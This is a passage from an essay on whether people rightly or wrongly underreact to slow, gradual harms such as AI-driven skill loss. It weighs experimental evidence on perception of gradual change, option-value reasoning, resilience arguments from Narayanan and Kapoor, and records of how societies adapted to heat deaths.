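Records should help because they show the whole change at once, but people's judgement still depends on the form of the record. As an undergraduate at Princeton, Grace Liu learned that the local lake no longer froze reliably and that older residents missed skating on it. The town had no dramatic floods or fires, and warmer winters alone had made little impression. This led to the series of experiments that Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) report in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

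In one experiment, 799 participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a chart showing only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their own account of the work. The lake chart raised the perceived impact of climate change by 0.40 standard deviations. According to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average rating on a ten-point scale was 7.5 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature graph. Data from real lakes gave a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7.

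On the bias view, the temperature curve obscures a loss that the lake chart makes clear. This reading has some merit, because skaters need to know whether the ice will hold, not the average temperature, and a rise of a degree or two in a mild winter can remove the ice completely. By that standard, the people who saw the temperature curve underestimated what had happened to the town.

The researchers' own explanation is less flattering to the lake chart. In a follow-up experiment they asked whether people could see a point at which the pattern suddenly shifted. Seventy-three percent of those who saw the lake chart said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the curve. People who saw a sudden shift also rated the impact higher, whichever chart they had. The underlying change was gradual, so Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion". (They acknowledge that emotional connection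 and ease of reading could contribute as well.)

People who saw only the lake chart also thought the *temperature* had changed more than people who saw the temperature graph did, which strengthens the case for an illusion. The charts may have given the two groups different information about skating, but the group with the temperature graph had better evidence about temperature and judged the change to be smaller. The lake chart seems to have both drawn attention to a real loss and made the change look more sudden than it was.

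The experiment shows that the way a record is presented can shift people's judgement of a trend by about a tenth of the scale, which is a modest effect. Even participants who saw the temperature curve rated the impact 6.6 out of 10, so they were not indifferent to it. The experiment cannot show how worried people ought to be, because there is no correct score for the impact of climate change on a fictional town. Participants were also given a graph to rate, whereas citizens have to come across a slow trend among everything else in the news.

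For AI, a similar chart might show whether each year's new doctors could pass a diagnostic exam without assistance. A line showing average scores falling by a point a year would probably worry people less, even if it described the same decline. A critic of the bias view could reply that someone who wants to alarm people can always find a cut-off that produces a dramatic chart.

### Small news and large sums

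The effect also appears in share trading, where mistakes lose money, as they don't when participants rate a town or a cartoon. In *Frog in the Pan*, Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014) tested whether investors pay too little attention to news that arrives steadily in small amounts. They used momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep outperforming those that have done badly. If investors absorbed news at once, past returns should not predict future ones.

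The researchers compared shares that had made similar total gains or losses along different paths. Betting on momentum earned 5.94 percent on shares that had moved in many small steps, but lost 2.07 percent on shares that had moved in a few jumps. The profit on the first group did not reverse in the long run, as it probably would have if investors had overreacted. The likelier explanation is that they had underreacted and the price was catching up. In *A frog in every pan*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern between linked firms. Investors were slow to apply continuous news about one company to the shares of connected companies, but they quickly absorbed news that arrived in large pieces.

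This is strong evidence that slowness can mislead people even when they have money at risk and all the figures available. But the prices did catch up, which gives some support to the other side. Anyone who spots slow news before the rest of the market can profit by trading on it, and that trading helps correct the price. Noticing early that a profession is losing its skills brings no comparable profit, so public attention may lag for longer than share prices do, though newspapers, unions and opposition parties have their own reasons to draw attention to neglected problems. Da and colleagues found that media coverage, which tends to go with sudden news, weakened the effect.

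#### Why small steps get less response

Some evidence conflicts with economists' initial view that people underreact to gradual change because their attention is limited. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Offerman and colleagues in which players chose how much to pay into a shared fund and received a subsidy for contributing. Contributions rose by 2.86 when the subsidy rose quickly, but by only 0.73 when it rose gradually. Distracting players with a second task made no difference, though it should have if limited attention were the cause. Offerman's explanation was that thinking takes effort, so people stick with an old decision until a large change makes them reconsider it. This may be the closest laboratory parallel to public inaction, since a voter can know about a trend without having rethought anything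 because of it.

Liang and colleagues proposed surprise instead. They asked 109 students to predict the next number in a sequence between 0 and 50. In one block of 100 trials the typical number moved by 5 at a time, with enough random scatter to make the change look smooth. In the other block it jumped by 10. The researchers measured the *learning rate*, the share of the last error by which a student corrected the next guess:

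new guess = old guess + learning rate × error.

A rate of 0 means ignoring the latest number, and a rate of 1 means adopting it completely. The students' average rate was 0.693 after a jump and 0.528 during gradual change, which was about the same as when the numbers fluctuated with no trend. So the students were treating a real trend much like noise.

However, a higher rate after a jump is not obviously a sign of bias. The random scatter had a standard deviation of 1.7, so a jump of 10 was almost six standard deviations. A good statistician would also conclude that the old pattern had ended and give much more weight to the new number.

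The slower learning also did the students little harm. If a number rises by *d* per trial and a person corrects a share *a* of each error, the guess settles at a constant distance *d*/*a* behind the number. The trend in the gradual block averaged about 0.5 per trial, so a student with a learning rate (*a*) of 0.528 would lag by roughly 0.95 on a scale of 50, and one with a rate of 0.693 would lag by 0.72. The students' actual errors averaged 2.6 in the gradual trials, much of that from random scatter, compared with 10.5 when the number jumped.

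That result supports the adaptation view. But a person who keeps up with a slow change is also never surprised by it. A handler could know accurately each month how little judgment remains, and never get the surprise that leads people to stop and reconsider. On this version of the bias view, people can estimate the harm correctly and still fail to act on it. The number task could not test this, because predicting the numbers was all the students had to do.

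#### Gradual misconduct

For years, the best-known evidence on slow moral decline came from an experiment with jars of pennies. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people check estimates of how much money was in a jar. Checkers earned more by approving high estimates but ran a small risk of a fine. The jars always held about $10. Half of the checkers saw estimates that stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the others saw estimates that rose by 40 cents a round to the same figure. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, people approved 52 percent of them after the slow rise and 24 percent after the jump.

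That experiment should no longer count as evidence for the bias view, though it would be excellent support if its results were reliable. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of one of the paper's studies had failed to confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. Gino helped collect the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. Later work, including that of Liang and colleagues, still cites the experiment as support.

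Other research on the slippery slope concerns people's own behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which participants cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities to cheat began small and grew. This might apply to a handler who skims one AI recommendation, then ten, and eventually approves them all unread. The experiment does not show that onlookers tolerate a slow decline in other people's behaviour, which a claim about public opinion would require.

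### Harms that build up while people wait

The final part of the argument is that some harms accumulate, and that people badly misjudge how much worse waiting makes them. Without this step, the bias view could be right about perception and still not matter much, because responding late to a slow harm does little damage if people can undo it quickly.

In work published in 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested whether graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. It accumulates like water in a bath, where the level keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, even while somebody is slowly turning the tap down. Most of the students believed that the level of carbon dioxide could stabilize while emissions exceeded removal. People who make that mistake will find "wait and see" attractive, because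 they expect that cutting emissions once the damage is obvious would soon stop the problem from growing.

A company can gradually lose its skilled staff in the same way. Suppose the insurer has 100 experienced claims handlers. Five retire each year, and five trainees who have completed five years of training replace them. When the AI system takes over the simple claims that trainees used to learn on, the company dismisses its trainees and stops hiring new ones. Four years later, it still has 80 experienced handlers and no complaints. Errors become obvious only in year eight, when 60 handlers are left, and the company immediately restarts training at the old rate.

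The first five new handlers qualify in year thirteen, when 35 of the original experts remain. From then on, five people join and five leave each year, so returning to the old policy holds the number of experts at 40 but does not raise it. To get back to 100, the insurer would have to train more people each year than it ever has, with fewer than half the teachers. If it had acted in year four, when nothing seemed wrong, the number would have settled at 60.

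This company loses five experts each year it waits, and the visible damage is little help in deciding when to act. By the time the errors appear, five more years of losses are unavoidable. A moving baseline makes this worse, because a staff that shrinks by five a year never looks much smaller than the one people remember.

Governments and companies employ people who can do the sums, and the public can support a carbon budget without understanding it. Critics of the bathtub experiments therefore usually object that a puzzle about flows is a poor guide to policy. But those experts still need permission to act before the harm is visible, and voters who think the harm will stop growing as soon as someone reduces its cause have little reason to give it.

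A more serious objection is that the insurer's result depends on numbers chosen to produce it. If training took six months instead of five years, the insurer could wait for the errors, lose a few more people and recover fairly easily by hiring extra trainees. Experiments on whether people persist less after using AI are one way to start finding out which case is more realistic. Waiting also has some value, because by year eight the AI system might be good enough that 40 experts are plenty, and an insurer that had kept training five a year would have spent a lot of money on a skill it no longer needed.

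## The case that slow change deserves less alarm

An insurer that waits until year eight to restart training ends up with 40 experienced claims handlers instead of 100, but it has also had eight years to find out whether it still needs 100. Defenders of the adaptation view emphasize this extra time. They agree that slow harms can be serious, and some think they are the most important harms AI will cause. But they argue that a harm spread over years normally does less damage than the same harm on a single day, and that the extra time lets people understand it and act on it. If they are right, people who worry less about the slow version are responding to a real difference.

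### The same number of deaths, sooner or later

People react much more strongly to an event that kills 100 people at once than to one that kills 10 a year for a decade. Psychologists often call this a bias because the death toll is the same. The stronger reaction can also cause harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal road crashes increased. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) respond that such events should be compared by people-years, the number of people alive in each year added up over time, rather than by death toll.

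The paper's simplest example is a population of 40, with ten each of children, young adults, older adults and elderly people. In each period every young adult has one child, everyone moves up an age group and the elderly die, so the total stays at 40. The example then considers the deaths of five young adults, either all in the first period or one in each of the first five. The last column of the table applies the same rules to a case the paper leaves out, in which one young adult dies every period without end.

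| Period | Five die at once | One dies per period, five in all | One dies per period, without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 21 |

Both populations that lose five people settle at 30, but the sudden loss gets there sooner. The gaps between the two columns are 4, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the sudden loss costs 20 more people-years. (The paper treats each period as a year here, although a whole generation passes in it.)

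The entire saving of 20 people-years comes from postponing deaths. Each death of a young adult eventually leaves the population two people smaller, because the victim's descendants are missing too, so delaying one death by one period saves two people-years. The five slow deaths come 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 periods later than the sudden ones. That is ten periods of delay in total, which saves 20 people-years.

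The slow version's advantage disappears if the five victims are elderly, because they leave no gap in later generations. Both versions then lose exactly five people-years. Bodemer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger simulation with 160 people, where the harm killed half of one age group either at once or over ten years. When it struck children or young adults, the sudden version remained worse throughout the simulated century. When it struck older groups, the difference was smaller, shrank over time and sometimes reversed. When the simulation used the 2010 population of the United States, the sudden version was worse whichever age group it struck.

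The researchers also fixed the number of deaths in advance, which is a bigger limitation. Their slow harm kills five people and then stops, but the dispute over AI is largely about whether slow harms stop. The last column shows a slow harm that continues. By the tenth period it has caused the loss of 100 people-years, compared with 95 for the sudden harm, and the gap keeps growing after that.

Because the model fixes the total number of deaths, it also leaves out the adaptation view's main advantage, which is that people can try to prevent the later deaths. If a doctor found a cure after the second death, the population would settle at 36. If all five people died on the same day, there would be no time to look for a cure. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that a loss of a given size is less bad when it comes later. If an insurer is going to lose exactly ten handlers, it is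 better off losing them one at a time than all on the same day.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Time also helps people find out whether a harm is real. Economists have a precise way of valuing this, developed largely in work on wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but it cannot undo the flooding once it has happened. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the ability to decide later has a value of its own when better information is on the way, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

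Suppose the insurer suspects that its handlers are losing a skill it will need. There is a 50 percent chance that it is right, in which case the loss will do 100 units of damage. A training programme would prevent the damage and cost 40 units. If the insurer starts the programme now, it pays 40 whether or not it was right. If it never starts the programme, its expected cost is 50.

The insurer could also wait a year and test the suspicion by having some handlers decide old claims unaided. If the suspicion is right, the insurer suffers 10 units of damage that year and then pays 40 for the programme. If it is wrong, the insurer pays nothing. The expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × (10 + 40) = 25 units, which is less than either alternative. A manager who waited and stayed fairly calm during that year would be making the best decision available.

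The result changes if the damage becomes permanent while the insurer waits. Suppose the only people who can teach the skill retire during the year, so the insurer can no longer prevent 70 of the 100 units of damage. Spending 40 to prevent the remaining 30 would then make no sense, so the insurer would have to accept the full loss.

| Choice | Expected cost if a year's delay does 10 units of damage | Expected cost if a year's delay makes 70 units permanent |
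|---|---|---|
| Start training now | 40 | 40 |
| Never start | 50 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 25 | 50 |

In general, if *p* is the chance that the harm is real, *c* the cost of preventing it and *L* the damage that becomes permanent during the wait, waiting costs *p*(*L* + *c*) as long as prevention is still worthwhile afterwards. That is less than acting now when

*L* < *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

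If the harm has an even chance of being real and acting now costs 40 units, waiting is the better choice for the insurer as long as it makes less than 40 units of harm permanent. If the insurer is already 80 percent sure of the harm, that limit falls to 10 units.

Irreversible harm therefore reverses the argument. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity that may do irreversible damage, even before anyone knows how bad the damage is. Their reasoning favours whichever step is easier to undo. For the insurer, that probably means keeping some trainees while it tries out the AI system, since it can dismiss them later more easily than it can replace a lost generation of teachers. But a strict law can also be hard to repeal, so the argument doesn't automatically favour regulation. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for AI governance, applies similar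 reasoning to policy, arguing that uncertainty about AI makes it tempting to postpone action, "but delay carries its own risks".

The calculation also assumes that the insurer learns something during the year. If nobody tests the handlers, the insurer will be just as uncertain at the end of it. Waiting and then starting the programme anyway would cost 45 units on average, more than starting at once. Option value therefore justifies calm only when someone is investigating the possible harm.

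### Small steps and recoverable errors

Political scientists have made a broader case for correcting problems as they appear. Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) begins with an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. Real administrators compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and adjust it when the results come in. Nobody has the knowledge or time to follow the theoretical method, which is to list every value at stake and every possible policy, then work out which policy serves the values best.

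Lindblom thought that making policy in small steps was usually better as well as more common. A small step resembles earlier steps, so the administrator has some idea what it will do. Its results test the prediction behind it, and if the prediction was wrong, the administrator can often repair the mistake fairly quickly. A large step has none of these advantages. But Lindblom also saw that people who compare only similar policies may never consider a much better one that is very different.

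Aaron Wildavsky applied a similar argument to danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished *anticipation*, predicting and preventing dangers, from *resilience*, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. Anticipation works well when people know both what will go wrong and what to do about it. Otherwise they spend money on hazards that never occur and have less left for the ones nobody foresaw.

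Wildavsky also pointed out that safety and danger often come from the same activity. Joggers are more likely to have a heart attack while running, but the exercise lowers their risk the rest of the time, so banning jogging would take away that protection. Similarly, a hospital that refused to use an AI system until somebody proved it harmless would never learn which tasks the system did better than its doctors, or what went wrong when they relied on it.

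Trial and error seems well suited to gradual harms because each error is small enough to survive, but it also requires people to recognize an error and connect it to its cause. They can do this when a bad drug makes patients sick within a week, but not when the insurer stops training, because the first obvious mistakes come eight years later, when the managers may have changed and several other causes are plausible. The insurer could take many small steps in that time without learning anything from them. The case for trial and error therefore depends more on how soon the results of each step become clear than on how large the step is.

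### Reasons to think people fear decline too much

The adaptation view defends low concern as reasonable. Some psychologists have found evidence for a stronger position, that people are often too pessimistic about decline, about other people and about their own ability to cope. If so, even the modest priority the public gives to slow AI harms might be too high.

#### Coping better than expected

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel, Timothy Wilson and colleagues compared how people expected to feel after a disappointment with how others felt after going through it. One study was about tenure, a permanent university teaching post. Assistant professors expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for years. Yet former assistant professors who had recently been denied it were not much less happy than those who had received it. The researchers attributed the gap to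 people overlooking their own ability to make sense of bad news, which works rather like an immune system.

This suggests that a claims handler who dreads losing a skill may be overestimating the misery, but we can infer much less from it about the skill itself. A teacher who becomes happy in another career has recovered from the refusal, but a handler who becomes happy with bad decisions has only stopped minding them. The study measured happiness, so it cannot distinguish adaptation from normalization. Using the mood of tweets to measure harm from the weather had the same problem.

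A later paper from the same group gives less support to the adaptation view. In *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad* (2004), Gilbert, Lieberman and colleagues imagine someone who walks to any place within a mile and cycles to places farther away. This person will reach a café two miles off sooner than a shop one mile off. They argued that people can similarly recover faster from a worse experience, because severe distress makes them do something about it and mild distress often doesn't. A slow harm that never becomes painful enough to make anyone act may therefore last longer than a sudden one that does more damage at first.

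#### Quick to see decline

In *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2017), Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein report ten studies in which people needed less evidence to conclude that something had got worse than that it had improved. Participants decided that a student or athlete had got worse after a few poor grades or bad games, but attributed a similar run of good results to luck. They also drew stronger conclusions from the same graph of the economy or public health when it seemed to show a decline. In another study, participants were more willing to bet real money that bad luck would continue than that good luck would.

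This is the most direct challenge to the idea that people tolerate one small loss after another, because these participants were quick to add up small losses. But the study compared decline with improvement, so it doesn't show that people notice a slow decline as readily as a sudden one. The participants also had the grades or scores in front of them, so they knew what to watch, like the volunteers who waited for a weight to grow heavier. The handlers at the insurer would first need someone to keep a similar record.

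A lower threshold for seeing decline than for seeing improvement may not be a mistake. Someone who treats a harmless fluctuation as a real decline wastes some effort, but missing a real decline can do much more harm. Whether people react too early depends on the consequences of each error as well as on the evidence, and O'Brien and Klein measured only the difference between the two thresholds.

#### Decline that did not happen

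In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert argue that people perceive a large moral decline that has not occurred. They collected 177 survey questions about whether people had become less moral, which pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Surveys from dozens of other countries gave similar results.

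The researchers then looked at how people described the morality of their own time, using 107 questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly over at least ten years. These questions drew more than 4 million answers between 1965 and 2020. Some were about experiences, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. The answers hardly changed over the decades. If kindness and honesty had been falling for seventy years, as people kept reporting, the later answers should have been noticeably worse.

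Mastroianni and Gilbert proposed that two tendencies together create the illusion. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, which makes the past look better. If so, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know personally, or the years before they were born, and the researchers found that it did in both cases.

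Supporters of the bias view can reasonably reply that if people judge each other by a standard that shifts with recent experience, their ratings of the present could stay level while behaviour slowly got worse. This objection applies less to questions about specific acts than to questions about general honesty. Other researchers have also found that strangers in American cooperation experiments became somewhat more cooperative between 1956 and 2017, which is hard to reconcile with a long moral collapse.

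The finding gives some reason to discount what Americans say about AI and society. Pew found Americans more pessimistic about what AI will do to people's creativity in general than about what chatbots do to their own. In the moral surveys, people are likewise gloomier about strangers than about their own circle. The worry about AI could still be right, because people who see decline everywhere will sometimes be right, and loss of skill through disuse has a plausible mechanism, unlike a general fall in decency.

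#### Problems that seem to stay as common as ever

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether people widen their idea of a problem as it gets rarer. In one experiment in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6 percent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to be consistent.

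The same thing happened with more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw more threat in neutral ones, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would have accepted before. People in a society that has solved most of a problem might therefore still feel that it has solved very little. This supports the adaptation view's claim that public alarm can outlast the harm.

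However, the effect also works in reverse. When the researchers made blue dots more common, participants became stricter about what they called blue. If slow AI harms are growing, the same effect would make people count fewer cases as harmful, much as the bias view predicts. People in an office where almost everyone relies on the AI system might reserve the word "dependent" for a colleague who cannot write an email without it. Whether the experiment counts for or against alarm over AI therefore depends on whether the harm is shrinking or growing, and people cannot tell which from their impressions.

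### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as normal technology

The best-known application of the adaptation view to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean harmless, and they compare AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality as well as wealth.

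The argument starts from the delay between a new capability and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, individuals and firms adopt them, and finally organizations change their structure and rules to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors were common but had produced little visible gain in productivity. To get those gains, factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and train and manage their workers differently.

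Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread as well, even if the technology improves quickly. That would give employers, courts and legislatures many chances to intervene, because most harm comes from how people use AI and not from its invention. However, the evidence on how fast AI is spreading is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident that adoption would be slow where errors are dangerous, but Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude in *Load-Bearing* that adoption in US critical infrastructure is already outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

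#### Slow harms as the main risk

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. They list job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, weaker social trust, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. They expect these harms to come from people and organizations using AI for their own ends, with AI amplifying weaknesses society already has.

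They relate this to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which AI disruptions pile up and weaken society until a trigger causes collapse. But they think Kasirzadeh relies too much on attackers, while their own concern is "the current path of capitalism". They also doubt that such harms threaten humanity's survival, though they consider the harms extremely serious. So two of the leading defenders of adaptation would probably say that the public gives slow harms too little priority, and they disagree with the alarmed side mainly about the remedy.

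Their remedy is resilience, which they define much as Wildavsky did, as the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They propose protecting the press and the labour market, hiring technical experts into government, and setting up early-warning systems. They also want companies to report harmful incidents and the law to protect whistleblowers. Most of these measures would help whether AI turned out to be an ordinary technology or something far more dangerous, which makes them easier to defend under uncertainty than a ban.

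#### The exception of social media

Self-driving cars are their example of successful correction. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, had worse safety results than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. When a car hits somebody, investigators can usually trace the injury to the vehicle, and the company's reputation suffers immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently from transport. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but establishing the cause is "extremely hard", the research is still contested, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

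Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that correction has lagged for social media is brief, but it matters because most of the gradual harms in this dispute resemble those of social media. Fading judgment, weaker trust and shrinking human influence do not produce an accident that someone can investigate. They have many possible causes, and the people affected may not know that anything has happened. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's example of financial regulation, the trading curbs that followed the "flash crash" of 2010, is a response to a sudden event.

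Narayanan and Kapoor partly filled this gap in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They wrote that the social effects of technology are hard to predict, citing AI companions and "AI psychosis" as harms that had surprised most observers. They thought that widely predicted election manipulation had not materialized. They argued that institutions should therefore prepare to react quickly to harms nobody foresaw. They also admitted that they had stressed resilience mainly for catastrophic risks and should have been clearer about its role in dealing with diffuse ones.

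#### Their position in 2026

They have since become less confident in the response. On slides from a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan described society's preparedness for catastrophic AI risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson largely accepted their view of the labour market but argued that AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. His article prompted a reply later that month.

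Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, still preferred resilience to restrictions on what companies may release. They cited the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back, and encryption later made online banking possible. But they called the policy response on resilience "underwhelming" and did not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. Resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend money and share information, and they doubted that the US federal government was good at this. Their essay concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a government that struggles to prepare for those is unlikely to do better with fading skills, which attract much less political pressure.

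By November, Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organization, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three maintain that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace, but they also say that institutions "need serious reforms" and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to people who want to preserve the status quo for its own sake.

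In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers that the whole framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves without human help. In a separate note, Narayanan argued that the need for human involvement keeps people in control, and that fully autonomous self-improvement could remove this safeguard. He considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

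These statements leave the adaptation view weaker as a forecast than as advice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. They believe societies *can* correct slow AI harms if they build the means to do it. A citizen who stays calm because experts expect adaptation overlooks that condition, and their 2026 essays describe a country that has mostly not met it.

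### Whether calm defeats itself

People correct a slow harm only if somebody is worried enough to demand it. If everyone expects others to fix the harm, nobody may start, and the expectation will prove false because people relied on it. Lindblom's administrator adjusts a policy after complaints, and the insurer tests its handlers only if someone suspects a problem.

This effect could be large. In the earlier example of a harm of 100 units, the expected damage was 28 with a 90 percent chance of correction and 92 with a 10 percent chance. If the 90 percent chance depended on public pressure, and general calm reduced it to 10 percent, calm that was reasonable before would become badly mistaken, although nobody had misjudged the harm or the record of past corrections. That record comes from societies in which some people were alarmed. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognize this, at least for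 the danger that governments will rush to adopt AI. In their 2025 essay, they ask people who work on AI safety to "keep up the pressure on policymakers".

Defenders of the adaptation view can answer that not everyone has to be alarmed. Most people don't worry about whether lifts are safe or tap water is clean, and they don't need to, because inspectors do. Lindblom thought democracies often worked this way. Many interests have a watchdog, such as a union, trade association or government department, which objects when others neglect that interest, so policy can take account of values that no single official has considered.

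A few watchers can be effective if they work independently. Suppose that fifty specialists each have only a 5 percent chance of spotting a slow harm in a given year. The chance that all fifty miss it is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent, so at least one will probably see it within the year. A journalist can then publicize the finding, and a court can hold a company responsible, while most of the public continues to think about rent and hospital waiting lists. On this account, the public's low attention to slow harms reflects a sensible division of labour. The surveys give this view some support. Large majorities of Americans favour safety standards for AI even though few name AI as the country's main problem, so specialists who raise an alarm would not have to persuade a hostile public.

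The reply is strong for harms that leave evidence. It is weaker if the fifty specialists all depend on the same data or the same AI system, because they will then tend to miss the same harms, and their combined chance of noticing one could fall back towards 5 percent. A court also usually needs a claimant with an identifiable injury, and an editor needs an event to report. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Coping Means Treating AI Not as a Gadget but as Governance* describes AI reaching most people as "many small defaults that quietly reallocate agency", and a default setting rarely produces an identifiable injury or a reportable event.

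Noticing a harm doesn't guarantee a response either. A specialist may need a budget, access to company records or a new law, and those depend on politicians, who respond to voters' priorities. Lift inspectors can work without public alarm because earlier governments gave them the power to shut a lift down. No inspector has comparable powers over most slow AI harms, and someone would have to care enough about those harms to create the post.

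Lost expertise is also a problem because the people who could detect it may be disappearing too. At the insurer, five experienced handlers retire every year, and they are the people most likely to notice that their colleagues can no longer judge a difficult claim.

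## Whether societies have corrected slow harms before

Low public concern is reasonable only if societies usually correct slow harms before most of the damage is done. The *response lag* is the time from the first good evidence of a harm to a response that reduces it. Defenders of adaptation often cite the ozone layer, where the lag was fairly short, and their critics cite asbestos, where it was very long. A single case can support almost any conclusion, so studies that measured correction across many places or many harms deserve more weight. There are only a few such studies, mostly about weather and chemicals.

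### Heat deaths and air conditioning

The best-measured success is the fall in deaths from hot weather in the United States. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) matched each state's monthly deaths from 1900 to 2004 with daily temperature records. In effect, it compared an unusually hot July in Illinois with other Julys in Illinois, after adjusting for anything that affected the whole country that month. The effect of a day averaging above 80 °F (27 °C) on deaths fell by about 75 percent over the century, with almost all of the fall after 1960. If hot days had stayed as deadly as they were earlier, about 20,000 more Americans would have died each year.

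The researchers considered electricity, access to doctors and air conditioning as explanations. States had acquired each at different speeds, so the researchers could test which made heat less deadly. Air conditioning accounted for essentially the whole decline. It was in 12 percent of homes in 1960, 55 percent in 1980 and, by the researchers' estimate, 87 percent in 2004.

States did not adopt air conditioning at random, so something else about the states that adopted it early might have saved the lives. Barreca and colleagues checked for this in several ways and found that air conditioning made no difference to deaths on cooler days. It protected people over 65 more than others, and it was associated with fewer deaths from heart and lung disease but not from car crashes or infections. A general improvement in health would probably not have produced that pattern.

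This is strong evidence that a society can greatly reduce a diffuse harm. It is weaker evidence about whether people notice a growing one, because heat had always killed people. Most buyers probably wanted a comfortable house and got a lower risk of death with it, which Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, call "incidental" adaptation. Low public concern about heat deaths did little damage here because discomfort gave people another reason to act, which a claims handler lacks if an AI system makes every working day easier.

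### Twenty-one tests of adaptation

Burke and colleagues looked for the same kind of progress in 21 outcomes, including crop yields, deaths, crime, civil conflict, incomes and storm damage. Each had at least 20 years of data. For an outcome that depends on temperature, the simplest version of their model is

outcome = *b* × temperature + other factors,

where they estimated *b*, the sensitivity, separately for each decade. If people are adapting, one more degree should do less harm in recent decades than it did in earlier ones.

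Harmful sensitivity fell in six of the 21 cases, including European wheat yields and violent crime in the United States. It rose in five, including maize and soybean yields in Brazil, civil conflict in Africa and suicide in the United States. The other ten showed no statistically significant change, possibly because the data were too noisy to reveal one. Some of the six improvements had also stalled. American maize, for example, became much less sensitive early in the period but has improved little since.

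Even the success with heat deaths looks less secure in this study. Using county records from 1968 onwards, Burke and colleagues also found that hot days became less deadly through the 2000s, but they have since become more deadly again. In the latest decade, a day at 30 °C did more harm than in either of the two previous decades, and only slightly less than in the 1970s and 1980s. Barreca's data ended in 2004, too early to show this increase.

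#### The objection from economic growth

In *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*, Burgess, Brown and colleagues think sensitivity to climate is the wrong measure. They separate the trend in an outcome into the effects of climate change, economic development and everything else, and find that development usually dominates. In their summary, *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, they point out that Brazilian cereal yields more than tripled in 50 years even though they may have become more sensitive to heat. Brown calls adaptation "a hugely underappreciated success story".

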